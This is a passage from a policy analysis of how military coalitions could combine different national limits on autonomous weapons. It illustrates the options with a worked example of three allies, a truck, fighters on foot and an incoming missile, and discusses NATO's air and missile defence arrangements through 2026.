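The least demanding option is to apply each state's limit only to its own weapons. This is roughly what allies do now, because each keeps full command of its forces and answers to its own courts and parliament. No state has to negotiate or disclose anything, and a government can keep its promise because it covers only weapons that government controls.

The lead nation's limit could instead apply to the whole operation. This suits a small coalition in which one country supplies most of the equipment and staff, because everyone trains to one rule and officers do not have to check which country owns a drone. But a lead nation can tighten its partners' rules more easily than it can loosen them. If State B led the operation, its general could not order State A's crews to skip an approval that State A requires.

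Oktenli proposes that a shared system follow the most restrictive limit that any participating state has declared. He worries that a cautious ally could learn afterwards that it was party to a strike its own rules forbid. Under this strictest-rule approach, the shared system could not carry out such a strike, and allies would not have to agree on whose limit is right. A state with looser limits could still use its own drone with its own sensors as it liked.

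Allies could also agree on a common minimum of human control for shared systems and leave each state free to be stricter with its own weapons. They can fit the minimum to the task, for instance by requiring a person's approval for attacks on people but not for shooting down missiles. The minimum also stays the same when another government joins. The hard part is agreeing on it, though allies may find it easier to agree on procedures than on what to call them. According to an article in The Cove, Australia did not join a September 2025 statement to the UN expert group in favour of meaningful human control. The article does not recommend the phrase as a separate standard for Australia either, but it proposes procedures for AUKUS that it describes as consistent with the phrase's intent.

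Finally, restricted allies could stay out of particular targeting chains. State C could keep its radar in the coalition's air picture but disconnect it from any drone that may attack people. C then avoids contributing to attacks it objects to, the freer allies keep their speed, and investigators have fewer countries to question. However, the freer allies may resent C's withdrawal. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, warned that if some countries set higher thresholds for what they contribute, others may think the risk to life is not shared equally. Civilians may also be worse off if the drone loses a sensor that would have helped it recognise a bus.

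### What States A, B and C could attack

In the earlier example, only B has a weapon, so each arrangement has to determine what B may fire at. Consider three targets:

- The truck, with a driver, enters B's approved area 25 minutes after the approval.
- A group of enemy fighters is on foot in the same area.
- A missile will hit B's base in 10 seconds. B has an automatic gun there, but a person would need 15 seconds to review and approve the shot.

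The table assumes that the gun, like the drone, uses C's radar and A's software. It also assumes that B has approved the area around the base and treats missiles the same way as vehicles. For the common minimum, it assumes the allies agreed that a person must approve attacks on people and occupied vehicles.

| Arrangement | The truck | Fighters on foot | The missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each limit covers only its own state's weapons | B may fire | B may fire | B may fire |
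| A leads, and its limit covers all | Only after a person approves | Only after a person approves | No; approval comes too late |
| B leads, and its limit covers all | B may fire | B may fire | B may fire |
| C leads, and its limit covers all | Only if C counts an occupied truck as an object | No, if the machine decides | B may fire |
| Strictest rule | Only after a person approves, and only if C counts an occupied truck as an object | No | No; approval comes too late |
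| Common minimum | Only after a person approves | Only after a person approves | B may fire |
| Restricted allies stay out | B may fire, using its own sensors | B may fire, using its own sensors | B may fire, with C's radar but without A's software |

B has the same permissions in the first and last rows but less information in the last. In the first row, A's and C's limits don't protect the driver, even though B used their equipment to find the truck.

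The common minimum gives the most sensible results here, but partly because it is designed for exactly these three targets. Negotiators would have to write one without knowing what the enemy would send.

### The strictest rule as an intersection

The strictest-rule approach is easiest to define with sets. Each limit corresponds to the set of engagements it permits:

- A: every engagement that a person has approved
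- B: every engagement inside the approved area of 10 km by 10 km, within 30 minutes of the officer's approval of that area
- C: every engagement whose target is an object

The shared system may carry out only the engagements that belong to all three sets, which is their intersection:

A ∩ B ∩ C

A person must therefore approve the engagement, the target must be an object, and it must be within the area and time that B allows. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight kinds of engagement. Each limit on its own permits four, and the intersection permits one. Adding another ally's limit can only shrink the intersection or leave it unchanged.

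Sets are useful here because there may be no "most restrictive" limit. A classifier threshold of 0.9 is stricter than one of 0.5 because both are on the same scale, but B's and C's limits don't share a scale. B lets a machine attack fighters inside its area, which C forbids, while C lets a machine attack an empty truck outside that area, which B forbids. Neither limit is stricter than the other, but they still have an intersection, the set of attacks that both allow.

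The intersection can also be stricter than any of the three governments intended. If a person approves an attack on the fighters, C may not object, since its own soldiers presumably shoot at enemy fighters too, but software that applied C's rule literally would still block the attack.

Suppose instead that each limit applies only to engagements that no person has approved. B's and C's limits then each permit six of the eight kinds, and the intersection is the four kinds that a person has approved. The coalition would be following A's rule, so B's and C's limits would have no effect. Both versions are reasonable readings of "follow the strictest limit", and allies would have to choose one before anybody wrote the software.

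National rules for crewed aircraft raise the same problem. Euronews (2025) reports that one country may let its forces shoot down an intruding object based on radar readings, while another may require visual confirmation first. A joint patrol that followed both rules would always need visual confirmation, so in thick cloud it might let through a drone that the first country would have shot down.

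Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* proposes that coalitions compute such an intersection automatically, and presents this as a faster version of national caveats. The comparison is only partly right. Commanders in Afghanistan could pass a task to an ally with fewer restrictions, so the coalition could do almost anything that at least one capable member was willing to do. This is closer to a union of what the members allowed. The target vetoes over Kosovo were much more like an intersection.

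### Vetoes, delays and known limits

The strictest rule fails most seriously against the missile. B and C would both let the gun fire, but A's required approval would arrive five seconds after the missile. A rule meant to protect people would therefore forbid the defence and might lead to deaths on the base. A could solve this by declaring an exception for objects with nobody on board that will strike before a person can review them. But the exception would depend on a computer to determine that nobody was on board, and the Patriot's computer got this wrong about the British Tornado.

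Geopolitical Monitor's scheme addresses the problem by requiring more approvals for some kinds of attack than for others. States would sign orders electronically, and the hardware would reject an order without enough signatures. One state could authorise intercepting a confirmed incoming threat. An attack on a type of target the allies had vetted in advance could need a majority, and any other attack could need unanimous approval. Allies would negotiate these numbers before each deployment. In the example, B alone could authorise the shot at the missile, and two of the three states could authorise an attack on a vetted type of truck. Any one state could block an attack on the fighters if the allies had not vetted that category.

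The scheme combines this voting with a cap on autonomy, set at the level the most cautious member accepts. (The article calls the cap a "coalition floor", although it is an upper limit.) A state could be outvoted on whether to attack a truck, but the attack could not involve more autonomy than that state allows.

Every member of a strictest-rule system has a veto, however little it contributes. During the Kosovo campaign, governments vetoed individual targets, and other governments could try to change their minds. With a shared limit in software, C could rule out a whole category of attack by changing one line of its declaration. Geopolitical Monitor's cap adjusts whenever a state amends its declaration, so C could do this in the middle of an operation.

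The veto has limited force because B can disconnect C's radar and continue without it. If members can leave at any time, a strictest-rule system will probably become the arrangement where restricted allies stay out. B has reason to accept the strictest rule only while the shared data is worth more to it than the attacks it has to give up.

A shared system also has to wait for the slowest approval. The delay matters little for a fixed target such as a bridge. Country A could shorten the wait by accepting approval from any ally's trained officer, not only its own.

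An enemy that knew the strictest limit could exploit it. It could fire from close enough to leave the base only 10 seconds to respond, or jam the link to the person who has to approve the shot. If it cared little enough about its own soldiers, it could also put a person in everything it sends. Separate national limits invite the probing that Global Security Review warns about, and such probing may already be happening. Turkish Minute's *NATO says it intercepted last week's Iran-fired missile headed for Turkey* cites analysts who thought missile launches towards Turkey in March 2026 might have been tests of NATO's defences, although Iran denied launching them.

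This makes publishing limits risky. According to RFE/RL (2025), the rules of engagement for NATO's missions are secret, which should make them harder for enemies to predict. Global Security Review nevertheless proposes that allies publish "national authority profiles", which would state what their machines may attack, when a person must review the decision and how to recall the machine. Sharing these profiles only with allies would be safer, though an enemy could still probe for the limits.

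### Tools for applying the limits

Most of the proposed tools need each state to declare its limit in a form that software can apply. In Geopolitical Monitor's version, a state lists the levels of autonomy it recognises, what each level permits and the legal basis for it. In *Boundary Crossing*, Mavračić proposes "Policy Cards", rules that software checks at the moment of decision. In his hypothetical example, three coalition drones share a picture of a contested coast but follow different national rules, and a change to those rules takes effect within seconds.

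Some limits are much easier to put into software than others. B's limit needs only a clock and a position, and A's needs a record that somebody approved the engagement. C's limit requires the system to detect whether a person is present, so a sensor or classifier error could break C's rule without anyone noticing. Germany's requirement that humans decide over life and death cannot go into software until Germany specifies which decision it means. Having to fill in the declaration may be the most useful part of the exercise, although governments that have kept their wording vague for years could well leave that line blank.

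Declared limits also do not settle disputes about facts. CNAS (2025) describes a fictional case in which several drones assess the same target differently, and jamming prevents any human from deciding between them. Even allies with identical limits would have to choose whether to trust the drone that first identified the target, since it might have the best sensors, or treat any doubt as a reason to call off the strike.

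Jamming is also a problem for shared limits. Under Geopolitical Monitor's scheme, a drone that loses contact falls back to the most cautious limit in its standing permission, and needs fresh authorisation to do more once the link returns. This is a sensible precaution, but it lets an enemy reduce what the coalition may do by jamming its drones. The Modern War Institute recommends that testers track a weapon's permissions throughout a jamming attack to check, for example, whether short bursts of interference make it switch repeatedly between firing and holding fire. Lawyers would review the conditions for those switches before anyone used the weapon, since they cannot do so at the speed of an attack.

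Oktenli also wants the shared system to log which limit it applied at the moment of action. After the attack on the truck, such a log would show whether the drone had followed A's rule or B's. But allies keep their logs secret from one another. Geopolitical Monitor proposes that each state keep its own log and publish a hash of the relevant entries whenever data or an order passes to an ally. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. An agreed body could then confirm, without reading A's log, that A had not rewritten it after the strike. But a hash cannot show that an entry was true, and the false report of troops in contact at Kunduz would have passed this check. The farm workers' families would still need A to open its log.

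Global Security Review recommends a common stop procedure, which would let coalition forces halt any ally's machine in the same tested way. This would add a safeguard for B's drone. Allies would have to decide who may use the procedure, since a person who can halt everyone's weapons can also halt the defence of a base. They would also have to stop the enemy from forging the stop signal.

Devitt's advance control directives would record a commander's decisions before the machine acts. Her outline covers the machine's capabilities and expected surroundings, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for which functions, and the records the machine must keep. In a coalition, the directive would be a natural place to state which country's limit applies.

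Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that patients' advance care directives, the medical precedent for these directives, fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because it is hard to discuss every way an illness might develop. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind, and that people can restrict it to functions they can plan for. However, an enemy can still do something nobody planned for. She also observes that a patient's directive may be invalid if it rests on misleading or insufficient information. The same would apply to a directive that B's officer signed without knowing the error rate of A's classifier.

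None of these tools appears to have had a field trial with weapons from several countries. Geopolitical Monitor works through an AUKUS operation and a four-nation naval patrol on paper, and Mavračić's coastal mission is invented. Devitt proposes a method but reports no trial of it. The closest to a working system is an open-source prototype described in DIVE V3's *Secure Identity and Access Control for Coalition Networks*. The prototype checks every request for data against the user's clearance, country and role, and logs each decision. Software like this might enforce a rule about which allies may see C's radar data, but it does not control what a drone does with the data.

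Oktenli's cheapest suggestion is to rehearse disagreements in coalition exercises. Staff could practise what to do when A's reviewer is late, or when C withdraws its radar halfway through a mission. This needs no new technology, and staff would probably discover undeclared limits before an operation.

### NATO's principles of responsible use

In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Oktenli calls them real and serious but objects that they are not thresholds. They require each ally's systems to be accountable and governable, but do not determine which ally's limit prevails when two allies' systems act together.

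He is right about that, but the principles settle more of the example than he suggests. Governability includes being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, so B would seem to need a way to stop its drone, even though its own limit does not require one. Reliability involves testing a system for well-defined uses. Feeding A's results straight to B's drone is a new use, so it should need a new test. Traceability supports keeping the kind of log Oktenli wants.

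The principles leave the most disputed questions to the members. They do not require a person to approve each attack, forbid machines from attacking people, or set a maximum area or time. The ability to stop unintended behaviour would not help the driver if B's drone destroyed the truck as B intended. The principles also call for clear human responsibility without specifying whether the responsible person should come from A, B or C. A log can be traceable for its owner but closed to everyone else.

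### Missile defence, where allies agree in advance

In missile defence, governments have no time to consult. An engagement lasts minutes, sometimes seconds, so planning has to come first (NATO, 2016). Under the air and missile defence policy that NATO ministers endorsed in February 2025, members therefore permanently assign the alliance their national authority to defend allies. Commanders set the direction and allocate resources centrally, while units carry out the defence locally. Individual allies supply the radars and interceptors, and NATO's command system links them.

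According to NATO's *Ballistic Missile Intercept* (2016), the system calculates the missile's trajectory, evaluates the threat and determines the best option for intercepting it. In the accompanying timeline, the attacking missile's engines burn out a quarter of the way through its flight, and the interceptor launches at the halfway point and destroys the missile at three quarters. For a ten-minute flight, that leaves two and a half minutes between burnout and launch, ten times the 15 seconds that A's rule requires. Partners can therefore agree in advance to skip the call to national capitals and still have a person approve the shot.

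NATO has tested this arrangement far more thoroughly than any of the tools for combining limits on autonomy. In an early trial, it ran simulated engagements after linking its headquarters at Ramstein in Germany to Patriot batteries in Germany and the Netherlands and to an American warship, according to Shephard's *NATO step closer to BMD capability*. Shephard's *NATO's ballistic missile exercise sends signals to Russia* reports that a Dutch ship's sensor data cued an American interceptor in a successful live test at the first Formidable Shield exercise, off Scotland.

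On 4 March 2026, NATO used the arrangement against a real missile heading from Iran towards Turkey. According to a military spokesperson's statement reproduced in Joint Forces News' *NATO Increases Alliance-Wide Ballistic Missile Defence Posture* (2026), service members identified the missile, confirmed its trajectory, alerted defences on land and at sea, and launched an interceptor, all in less than ten minutes. The commander of NATO's Air Command immediately raised the alert level across the alliance. The North Atlantic Council discussed the change the next day and supported it unanimously.

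Turkish Minute cites open-source reports that an American destroyer fired the interceptor, but NATO had not confirmed this. Debris fell near the Turkish town of Dörtyol. NATO does not publish its engagement rules, so outsiders cannot tell who approved the launch or how much of that decision was automated.

Air defence against drones and aircraft is harder to arrange in advance, because a wrong identification can kill a crew. The countries that supplied jets to NATO's Baltic patrols used to keep the final decision on lethal force (ICDS, 2025). According to RFE/RL, Italian jets asked to shoot down drones over Poland would need permission from someone in Rome, while some other countries let NATO's commanders decide.

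The rules for NATO's Baltic air patrols changed in 2026. Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* reports that in spring the patrols opened fire for the first time in 22 years. A Romanian F-16 shot down a stray drone over Estonia on 19 May, and a French Rafale shot down another over Latvia on 8 June. At a July summit in Ankara, the allies agreed to turn the patrols into an air defence mission, which began on 1 August, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission*. NATO's supreme commander in Europe now holds the authority to fire and delegates it through an air operations centre to the pilot. Once staff have identified a threat and checked the risk to bystanders, Estonia's defence minister said, "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button".

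Countries may still attach caveats to their own jets. Großwald argues that NATO's military command, rather than a national government, would now be responsible for a misidentification. That may be true politically, but the pilot's state would probably remain legally responsible as well, because it keeps full command and can still refuse.

The Baltic change is part of a wider effort to settle such decisions in advance. DroneXL (2026), citing Politico, described a plan to let the supreme commander move air defences between countries and set alert levels without first asking each government for formal approval. By September, the top US Air Force officer in Europe was putting a new air defence plan into effect, according to *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* (Altman, 2026).

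These arrangements depend on members agreeing about what they are defending. On 20 November 2026, three Russian missiles entered Polish airspace. Eleven days later, NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte said that the allies still disagreed about shooting down missiles and drones over Ukraine, according to B.T.'s *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine* (2026).
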